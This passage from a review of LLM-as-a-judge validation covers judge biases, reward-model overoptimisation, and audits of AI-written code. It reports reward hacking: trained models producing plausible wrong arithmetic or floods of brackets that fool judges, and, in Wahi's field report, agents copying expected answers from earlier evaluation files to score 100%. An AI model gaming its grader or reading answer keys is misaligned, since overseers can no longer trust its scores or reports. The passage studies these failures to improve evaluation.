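Both judges were also too generous, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10. Correcting for this wouldn't make them any better at telling good answers from bad ones. LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but agreed less with the readers' scores on every measure. This shows that a poor judge can pass a consistency test almost perfectly. Both judges are small and dated, so we can't infer much from these results about how accurate the best current ones are.

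Disagreement within a group of judges is no better a guide to what people find difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small and medium-sized models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated on four qualities. They fitted a statistical model to each group's ratings to estimate how good each summary was, allowing for how strict each rater was and how hard it was to score well on each quality. They then measured how much individual ratings differed from the statistical model's predictions. Large differences mean the group found it hard to rate that quality of the summary.

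The judges' and people's estimates of overall quality correlated at 0.37. The scatter in each group's scores, measured for each quality of each summary, correlated at only 0.145. The judges had most trouble with consistency, or whether the source article supports the summary's claims. By Cong and colleagues' threshold, 75% of the summaries were hard for the judges to score on consistency, and 51% were hard for people. On coherence, or how well the summary holds together as a text, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people. When the judges agree about a summary, an evaluator therefore has little reason to assume that people would find it easy to score too.

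### A gap that may differ between systems

Few studies report the gap separately for each system, although a ranking depends on it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) provides one measurement. In its experiment on expectations, 162 people worked with a GPT or Claude model after reading a description that sometimes exaggerated or understated the model's abilities. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a job application message and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. To check these scores, three people rated 54 submissions for each task without knowing which model had helped or what score GPT-5 had given.

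| Model family | Average judge score | Average human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.15 |

The judge scored work done with GPT models 0.29 points higher than work done with Claude models. People also scored the GPT work higher, but by only 0.12 points. The judge was itself a GPT model, so it may have favoured its own family.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Morabito and colleagues report that the 0.18-point difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so a judge with no such preference could have produced it by chance. The judge's scores also correlated less well with people's for GPT submissions (0.18) than for Claude submissions (0.48), but each group contained only about 27 participants' work, so chance could easily explain that too. The sample was too small to confirm or rule out a problem.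 An evaluator comparing two systems only 0.2 points apart would need many more human ratings of both.

Morabito and colleagues also argue that the judge did about as well as anyone could on such subjective tasks. Its scores correlated with the human average at 0.301, and individual raters correlated with each other at 0.298. The comparison favours the judge. An average of three raters is less noisy than a single rater, so anything that tracks quality will correlate better with the average. A fairer standard is how well a fourth person, similar to the other three, would correlate with their average. If the raters are equally reliable, that is

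√3 × r / √(1 + 2r)

where r is the average correlation between two raters.

| Task | Two raters | Expected for a fourth rater against the average | Judge against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a picture | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Application message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

By this standard, the judge was slightly better than another person at comparing pictures with a target, and about half as good on the two writing tasks. The samples are small, so the individual figures are rough. But the overall correlation of 0.301 covers one task where the judge could replace a rater and two where it probably couldn't.

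### Overall correlation and choice among answers to one prompt

Averaging over tasks can also mislead when people use a judge to choose between answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two with 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives both easy answers 0.85 and both hard answers 0.25. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.99 because they separate the easy prompt from the hard one. But the two answers to each prompt get the same score, so the judge can't pick the better one more often than a coin toss would.

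This is close to what happened in the study of Chatbot Arena prompts by Landesberg, where the judge's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The overall correlation is the sum of a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences among answers to the same prompt:

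overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only about 0.06 to the overall correlation, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.41. A judge whose scores for answers to the same prompt bore no relation to their quality could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41, which many evaluators would accept.

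When the judge had to choose the best of four answers, it picked the one with the highest reference score 31.6% of the time, versus about 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved only 21% of the possible improvement, largely because of ties. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty different values.

Landesberg then had the same judge compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. Among pairs that had tied on separate scores although their reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so separate scoring had missed differences that the judge could often detect.

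The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The improvement was also less reliable when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

Landesberg suggests that overall correlation may still be adequate for comparing systems over many prompts, but this seems too generous when the systems answer the same prompts, as they usually do. A prompt's difficulty then affects both systems' scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. The remaining difference depends on how the judge scores different answers to the same prompt, which overall correlation mostly doesn't measure. Averaging over thousands of prompts can offset the judge's random errors but not, as noted earlier, a consistent preference for one system's style. Evaluators who plan to rank systems, like those who plan to choose among drafts, therefore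 need to check agreement within prompts.

### Other outputs, readers and systems

An agreement figure depends on the mix of requests in the sample, which the researchers chose. SciIntBench's 90.8% comes from nearly equal numbers of five kinds of request. If half the requests had been Covert and the rest evenly divided, the same judge with the same error rates would have agreed with readers on about 86%. Someone whose users mostly ask in the Covert style should expect 78%, give or take about 6 points, since that figure comes from 197 responses. An evaluator needs to know what outputs look like in actual use before applying any of these numbers.

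Changing the human readers can matter as much. Cong and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the seven largest judges. For the same judges and summaries, the rank correlation between judge and human estimates of quality was 0.41 when the human ratings came from both experts and crowd workers, and 0.69 when they came from the three experts alone.

A new system is harder to account for because it may make kinds of mistakes that the sample didn't contain. Tiwari's judges scored answers from a model whose failures are often obvious. The Polish texts contained errors in fluent legal prose, which their judge missed. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, and validating a judge on one system may not show how it will score a newer one.

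Agreement studies also do little to explain why a judge goes wrong. Karp and colleagues suspect that their judge focused on the surface of the texts and missed faults in the reasoning. But their three texts differed in length, vocabulary, structure and legal quality, so the scores can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Larger samples have the same problem. If longer answers get higher scores, the judge may be rewarding length, or the longer answers may be better. To separate the two, researchers have to change one feature of a text without changing its quality and see whether the score changes.

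## Controlled experiments: changing the text and optimising for the judge

A verdict that changes after such an edit is weak evidence on its own that the edit caused the change, because judges also change some verdicts when given the same text twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every unedited pair of answers twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after an edit. They gave the same material to two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so their results also indicate which effects have faded.

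### Length

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their 21 judges, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011. But they compared unedited answers. If the longer answers were slightly better, a judge indifferent to length would have chosen them slightly more often, so a correlation near zero could even mean that the judges preferred the shorter of two equally good answers.

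*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether judges prefer longer answers for their length or for their completeness. In one set of pairs, the longer answer was the shorter one plus filler. In another, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so the longer answer was more complete. Three of the five judges preferred the answers with filler, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the answers without it, at −0.12. When the extra length was useful, these four judges chose the longer answer 88% to 100% of the time. The three judges that preferred filler could therefore identify more complete answers, but they also rewarded length that added nothing.

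The newest judges seem to penalise padding rather than reward it. Lukassen and colleagues padded one of two correct answers to a mathematics or science question. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, whereas all five 2026 judges penalised it. Padding the clearer answer turned at least 5 verdicts in 100 against it, beyond what repeating the comparison would explain. Some of this may be sound judgement, since padding makes an answer harder to read and many people would mark it down too. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a judge's length bias favours the longer text.

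### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not change the winner. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the two 2024 judges, and at most 6 for the 2026 judges.

Norman and colleagues found more variation among judges in use in early 2026. They showed every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. The last two were also among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but part of what they repeated was their preference for one position.

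Older open models can be even worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. Random verdicts would reverse only half the time, so these judges must often have chosen by position instead of by the text.

Cheap replacements for language-model judges can reintroduce bias from answer order. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight showed this bias, and in the worst case swapping the answers changed 24% of verdicts. Two of the eight are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed no such bias when used as an ordinary judge.

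Evaluators can remove the effect by asking in both orders and averaging. This doubles the number of judgements and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, loses information about the quality of the two answers whenever the judge reverses its verdict, because the pair becomes a tie. If a judge reverses more than half its verdicts, most of the data ends up as ties.

### Authorship by the judge's own family

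A judge may favour text from its own model, or from other models by the same developer. Measuring how often it prefers these answers to others can't show on its own whether it is biased, because a strong model's answers are often better and an unbiased judge would prefer them too.

Awuni and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. They had one judge from each of the four families compare answers from all four, in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. The Qwen judge seemed to favour its own family by 16 percentage points on the obvious test, and the Yi judge not at all. But that test didn't account for answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. They then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge to see whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. The figures below are the average share of comparisons each family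 won, counting a tie or a reversed verdict as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Qwen and Yi get the same advantage, 7.6 points each, and the average across the four model families is 6.7 points. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard of chat models. Human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't explain the effect, though Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two people who agreed on only two thirds of the items.

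Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and by this measure text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable, token for token, as text from the others. When Awuni and colleagues included predictability in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They treat the figure as descriptive because they didn't vary predictability experimentally.

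If familiarity causes the bias, hiding who wrote an answer won't help much, and a test on medical answers supports this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet the Qwen judge still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

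*CAREBench* (2026), however, a child-safety benchmark that uses leading models both as judges and as systems under test, found no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's responses more often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may accept its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, in which case it would also accept a similar wrong answer from an equally able model. It shows self-preference only if it accepts its own wrong answers more often than those. This distinction matters less for reading a leaderboard than for understanding judges, because a score that is too high is a problem whatever the cause. On present evidence, self-preference amounts to a few points where it occurs, and some current judges may not have it.

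### Tone and the appearance of authority

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) comes closest to testing confident phrasing. Its answers consist of true and false statements, so their quality is known exactly. Each has a terse version and one with an added clause that sounds authoritative but has no content. Plain filler made judges less likely to favour an answer, whereas the authoritative clause could make them more likely to. The leading judges among the 15 tested were close to neutral. The added clause also makes an answer longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. It does suggest that apparent substance misled the weaker judges, and that counting words would not have detected this.

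Emotional tone still affects the best judges. Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The changes in tone affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the 2024 judges. The 2026 judges picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time before the edits and 77% to 84% afterwards, averaged over the tests of tone and padding. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also made the judges pick it less often.

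Both edits affect quality somewhat. An angry explanation of a physics problem may be less clear than a calm one, and it is reasonable to distrust a made-up source. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, possibly because the first group damaged the answers. People did not judge the edited answers again, so the size of the judges' error remains uncertain.

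People can also write text designed to make a judge accept a bad answer, and even trivial insertions have sometimes worked on strong judges.

### What happened when researchers optimised against a reward model

In these experiments, someone chose the edit in advance. Optimising for the judge's score instead keeps whatever raises it, including features that nobody thought to test.

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, the source of the earlier example about answer length. Reward models are language models adapted to return a single number predicting which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human readers, so that they could compute a true score whenever they needed one. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model to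 score highly on the smaller models.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The score from the large model rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of choosing the best of many drafts, the improvement in the true score followed

improvement = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier, and measures how far the outputs have moved from where they started. The constant α describes how much the first steps help, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β). At twice that distance, the true score is back where it started, although the proxy's score is higher than at any smaller d.

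As in the earlier example with five possible outputs, moderate optimisation helps, but a developer can't tell from the score when to stop and needs a separate measure of quality to locate the peak. The true score doesn't always rise and then fall. Wahi notes that later work has identified conditions under which it improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Gao and colleagues also compared one model with another, so their curve is not direct evidence about human readers.

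### Training a model against its own judgement

Zhou ran the corresponding experiment with a judge, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems that each have one correct whole-number answer. In each round, a small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged which answers were right, without an answer key. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the cycle once.

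A separate check compared the final answers with the official solutions. Neither the model nor the judge had access to this check, and training did not use it. If the judge's pass rate rose but accuracy did not, the judge's error must therefore have grown.

On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate for the model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 0.51 before the first round of optimisation, and it was 0.74 after the second. The untrained judge passed 65% of the wrong answers, and training raised this to 91%.

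The wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge. Zhou showed this on a subset of 128 questions by using the original judge to grade wrong answers from before and after training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the false-pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93, while the number of wrong answers stayed about the same. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and tidily formatted, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so a rule against long or oddly formatted answers wouldn't have caught them.

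When Zhou trained a model using the judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge's pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. Zhou then repeated the training with the same data and method but rewarded answers that matched the official solution. In this control run, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, which suggests that rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen in the first run.

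Optimising for the judge can inflate its scores even without training. In a second experiment, a Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and the experiment kept the one the judge scored highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the judge's pass rate from about 47% to about 88%, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A team that generates sixteen drafts and delivers the highest-scoring one is selecting in the same way, though with a better judge the quality of its drafts may improve more.

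### Why other judges made the same mistakes

The model might have learned the quirks of a single judge, so Zhou had other judges that took no part in the training mark the same answers. The panel in the last row consists of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and passes an answer only if all three accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
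| Qwen3-4B (the model's own) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the panel passed 65% of the wrong answers after training. Even in the mildest run, the panel's approval was by then almost worthless as evidence that an answer was right. It passed 64% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, so approval from all three judges raised the chance that an answer was right from 20% to about 23%.

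Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of them, while the other half look clumsy and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge then passes 50% of the wrong answers. If three judges made their mistakes independently, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they are lenient about the same answers, the figure is 36%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, it rises to 73%. Majority votes and averages have the same weakness, since any rule that counts approvals passes more wrong answers as those answers look better to all the judges.

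The published rates fit this account, except that most of the panel's failure after training came from each judge having become too lenient. Before training, the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers, but would have passed only 24% if the judges had made their mistakes independently. After training, it passed 55%, and would still have passed 47% if their mistakes had been independent.

When the panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73% on the smaller set of questions. The share passed by a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

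### Which systems are exposed

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong outputs, as noted earlier, because those are the only ones a judge can wrongly accept:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The bound is too loose to estimate a gap, but it does identify the systems whose scores optimisation can inflate most. If training does not change accuracy, it can only push the false-pass rate towards 1, and the gap then approaches its limit. Zhou compared the limit with the measured gap in several settings.

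| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The gap in the third row is small because the model was usually right, which left few wrong answers for the judge to pass. The judge still passed 54% of those wrong answers, so the small gap shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on single answers. The size of the gap depends on how often the system being judged is wrong, and a hard benchmark doesn't by itself produce a large one. On competition-style problems that the 4B model solved 64% of the time, the gap before any training was 9 points.

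### A judge that commits to its own answer first

Zhou added an instruction to solve the problem independently and reject the answer when in doubt, but the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers on the subset of 128 questions.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The judge could see the model's answer throughout. The false-pass rate fell to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. With a Llama judge, the false-pass rate fell almost as much, to 0.035.

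A judge that works out its answer independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems, which puts the limit near 0.07. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false-pass rate ten times that limit, so it can't have been working independently. It could solve most of the problems, but the answer it was grading influenced the solution it produced.

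A stricter version of this judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. When used as the training reward, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the score inflation, but the small model's accuracy in mathematics still didn't improve much.

The remedy requires two things that many evaluations lack, a judge that can do the task and an answer to match. On the programming problems, having the judge sketch its own solution first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the mathematics experiment, the judge in effect wrote an answer key, whereas two good due diligence memos on the same vendor may have almost no sentences in common. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.

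### How much weight Zhou's results can bear

These results come from one author, and the largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems developers now use as judges. Zhou also made the task artificially hard in the main experiment by having the models answer in a fixed format with reasoning switched off, so that accuracy would stay low and leave room for a gap. With reasoning allowed, the gap was 9 points instead of 74.

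The effect doesn't always appear, even under these conditions. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. In that repetition, the judge that solved the problem first also had reasoning switched on and eight times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may have come from extra computation.

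Still, the experiment on choosing among programs found a large gap even though it allowed full reasoning, because the model was right less than a third of the time. Developers use stronger models on harder tasks, where those models may be wrong just as often. It is not known whether the best current judges would give undeserved high scores as easily on such tasks. Their resistance to filler and to changes of order doesn't settle the question, because the errors that Zhou's training produced were errors of substance.

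### Training with a judge that has the answer key

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used the same mathematics problems but showed the judge the correct answer. The judge only had to compare the trained model's answer with the correct one and give a score from 1 to 5. The judge and the larger of the two trained models both had 1.5 billion parameters.

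| Reward and safeguard | Accuracy of the 1.5B model after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty for moving away from the original model | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 67.8% |
| Rule that checks the final answer, no safeguard | 72.9% |

Without a safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply while the trained model's accuracy collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues saw the model produce masses of brackets and invented formatting tags, which evidently disrupted the judge's grading. The optimisation destroyed an ability the model had, whereas accuracy in Zhou's experiment stayed flat. An answer key in the judge's instructions is therefore no protection if the model's output can stop the judge from using it.

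As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues propose *gradient regularisation*, which steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward, on the theory that high rewards there are often the judge's mistakes. It worked well here, but they acknowledge that it could fail if a judge were wrong over a broad range of answers, as may be the case with Zhou's plausible arithmetic. The results for this model size seem to come from single training runs, and a judge this small is easy to confuse, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact percentages.

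### Optimising prompts in a working system

The incident described earlier, involving vocabulary the judge favoured, comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on months of automated prompt revision for contract review and code assessment. One model rewrote the instructions, a judge scored the results, and the system kept whatever scored best.

On a set of 47 contract cases, some runs reached a pass rate of 100%. The agents under test could read files, and they copied the expected answers from earlier evaluation results in their workspace. In a clean environment without tools, the same system passed 68.1%. The judge was right that the copied answers matched the reference, so comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same texts would have shown excellent agreement.

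A badly written test case exposed the runs. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No reasonable reading of the contract leads to that answer, so a system that gave it must have seen the answer key. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

Two other incidents also came from faults in the scoring program or the data rather than from the judge's opinions. In one, an optimiser meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and, without reporting an error, recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric. In the other incident, a data fault had reversed some of the reference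 labels, and the optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match them.

Because these are one engineer's reports on his own systems, with small test sets and single runs, they can't show how common such failures are. They do show that optimisation exploits the whole scoring procedure, including files, default values and labels, so validating only the judge leaves the other parts unchecked.

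Wahi also tried to repair a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of stricter definitions and special rules left it no better than before. A fifth change moved the judge's written reasons ahead of its score, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Like Zhou's remedy, this change makes the judge do some work before it gives a verdict. But the judge matched the reference scores on only five more of the 54 code directories than before the change, and only three more than with the original rubric. A model had also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

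### Validation before and after optimisation

In Zhou's figures, the judge passed 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones before training. An evaluator who had measured these rates beforehand could have used them to calculate the true accuracy from the judge's overall pass rate. The pass rate of 72% gives an accuracy of 21%, which is correct.

After training, the judge passes 94% of the answers. The same correction turns this into an accuracy of 92%, while the true accuracy is 20%. The judge's error rates changed because the answers did, even if the judge is the same program as before. The original validation would not have revealed this, however careful it was.

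Switching to a new judge after optimisation offers less protection than it seems to. The larger Qwen judge had never been part of the reward, yet it ended up passing 85% of the wrong answers. The same caution applies when evaluators tune the judge. Wahi adjusted one on 15 code directories until it agreed exactly with the human scores on 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it agreed with the reference scores on only 51.9%. Agreement measured on outputs used for tuning, or on outputs from before the system was optimised, applies only to those outputs. To measure the judge's error rates on the optimised system, an evaluator has to draw a fresh sample of its current outputs and have them checked by a method that played no part in the optimisation.

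## Audits: experts reading outputs that already had a score

In an audit, experts read outputs that already have a score and decide whether they would use them, rather than working from the judge's criteria as readers usually do in an agreement study. A lawyer who audited the due diligence memo described earlier would object to the misread liability clause even though the rubric doesn't mention it. Auditors also need to record why they rejected an output, because the size of the disagreement doesn't show whether the grader misapplied a criterion or was never given it.

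Auditors often choose what to read by its score, which determines the errors they can find. For pass/fail scoring, the gap can also be written as

gap = pass rate × share of passes that are bad − fail rate × share of fails that are good

Reading only outputs that passed gives the first product, and reading only outputs that failed gives the second.

### Code changes that had passed their tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an audit of AI-written code. A test suite had graded the code, not a language model, so the results show the general problem with proxies but don't measure the accuracy of model judges.

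The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. An AI system writes a change to fix each problem, and the benchmark then runs tests written by the developers who originally fixed it. In a real project, a maintainer also has to read the change and decide whether to merge it.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 seem to be the failed changes that METR used for a separate check. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, though METR concedes that they may have guessed some of the sources from the style.

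The reviews took place on GitHub, as they normally would, and ended in a decision to accept the change or request further work. METR made some allowances for the models by removing stray debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the models hadn't been told to write. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests.

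Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, the two differences imply roughly these averages for the five models:

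| Outcome | Out of 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Change passes the tests | 58 |
| Maintainer accepts it, adjusted | 33 |
| Maintainer accepts it, unadjusted | 23 |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. Its baseline also comes from only 47 human changes, and the standard error leaves out the uncertainty from that small sample. Given sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted difference between 16 and 30 points. The tests were clearly too generous, but the adjusted difference of 24.2 points is less precise than its standard error suggests.

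METR also asked the maintainers how far each change had come towards being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes met this looser standard. The models' success rate, without any adjustment, was still 23.8 points below the automatic score, so fussy maintainers alone probably don't explain the gap.

The adjusted difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the tests were worse for pytest or its maintainer was stricter.

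### Why maintainers rejected working code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, and others broke unrelated parts of the project. Tests are supposed to catch such faults, so the grader should have failed these changes. The maintainers rejected other changes for quality problems that the tests didn't check for, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

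Code quality, which mattered to the people who had to maintain the code, differed between models in ways that the automatic score didn't measure. The three models had nearly the same number of changes pass the tests (60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models, and most of the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

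METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are less stable than the pass rates because most tasks are similar in length, so METR had to extrapolate.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5), a difference significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score. METR calls the evidence of a trend weak.

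METR's main analysis also assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found that a valid change had failed the tests for one of the 27. If that rate held generally, the gap would hardly change. But METR didn't select the 31 at random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would be about 12 points instead of 24.

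METR notes that the audit doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The newest model in the audit dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR argues that a benchmark score of 60% shouldn't be read to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

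### METR's smaller study of 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found an even larger difference on 18 tasks from two big open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

The zero result is based on only four changes that passed the tests but were unacceptable, because the other 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests. A model whose passing changes were acceptable half the time would still produce four bad ones in a row about once in 16 tries, so the study's list of faults is more useful than the zero.

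| Fault | Among the 11 changes that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests went with a large drop in functional errors, as it should, but little or no drop in other kinds of problems. The percentages are very rough because there were so few changes, but they suggest why a test score can measure one quality well and still be nearly useless for judging whether the work is finished.

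A strict yes-or-no review can understate how much of the work is done, because a rejected change can still be useful. METR estimated that the four passing changes needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. The tests overstate how often the work is finished, since no maintainer would merge these changes unaltered, but by this rough estimate a developer who started from the model's version might still save time.

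The two METR studies can't be compared to measure progress. The human solutions in the 2025 study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2025 reviewers also knew that a model had written the code, and they counted missing tests as a fault, which the 2026 maintainers were told to ignore.

### Research papers with a model's review

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, audited papers that a language model had scored. They had three AI agents each write 39 computer science papers and run the experiments for them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system that is given only the manuscript, scored the papers on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, it also scored 200 papers that people had submitted to the conference in 2025.

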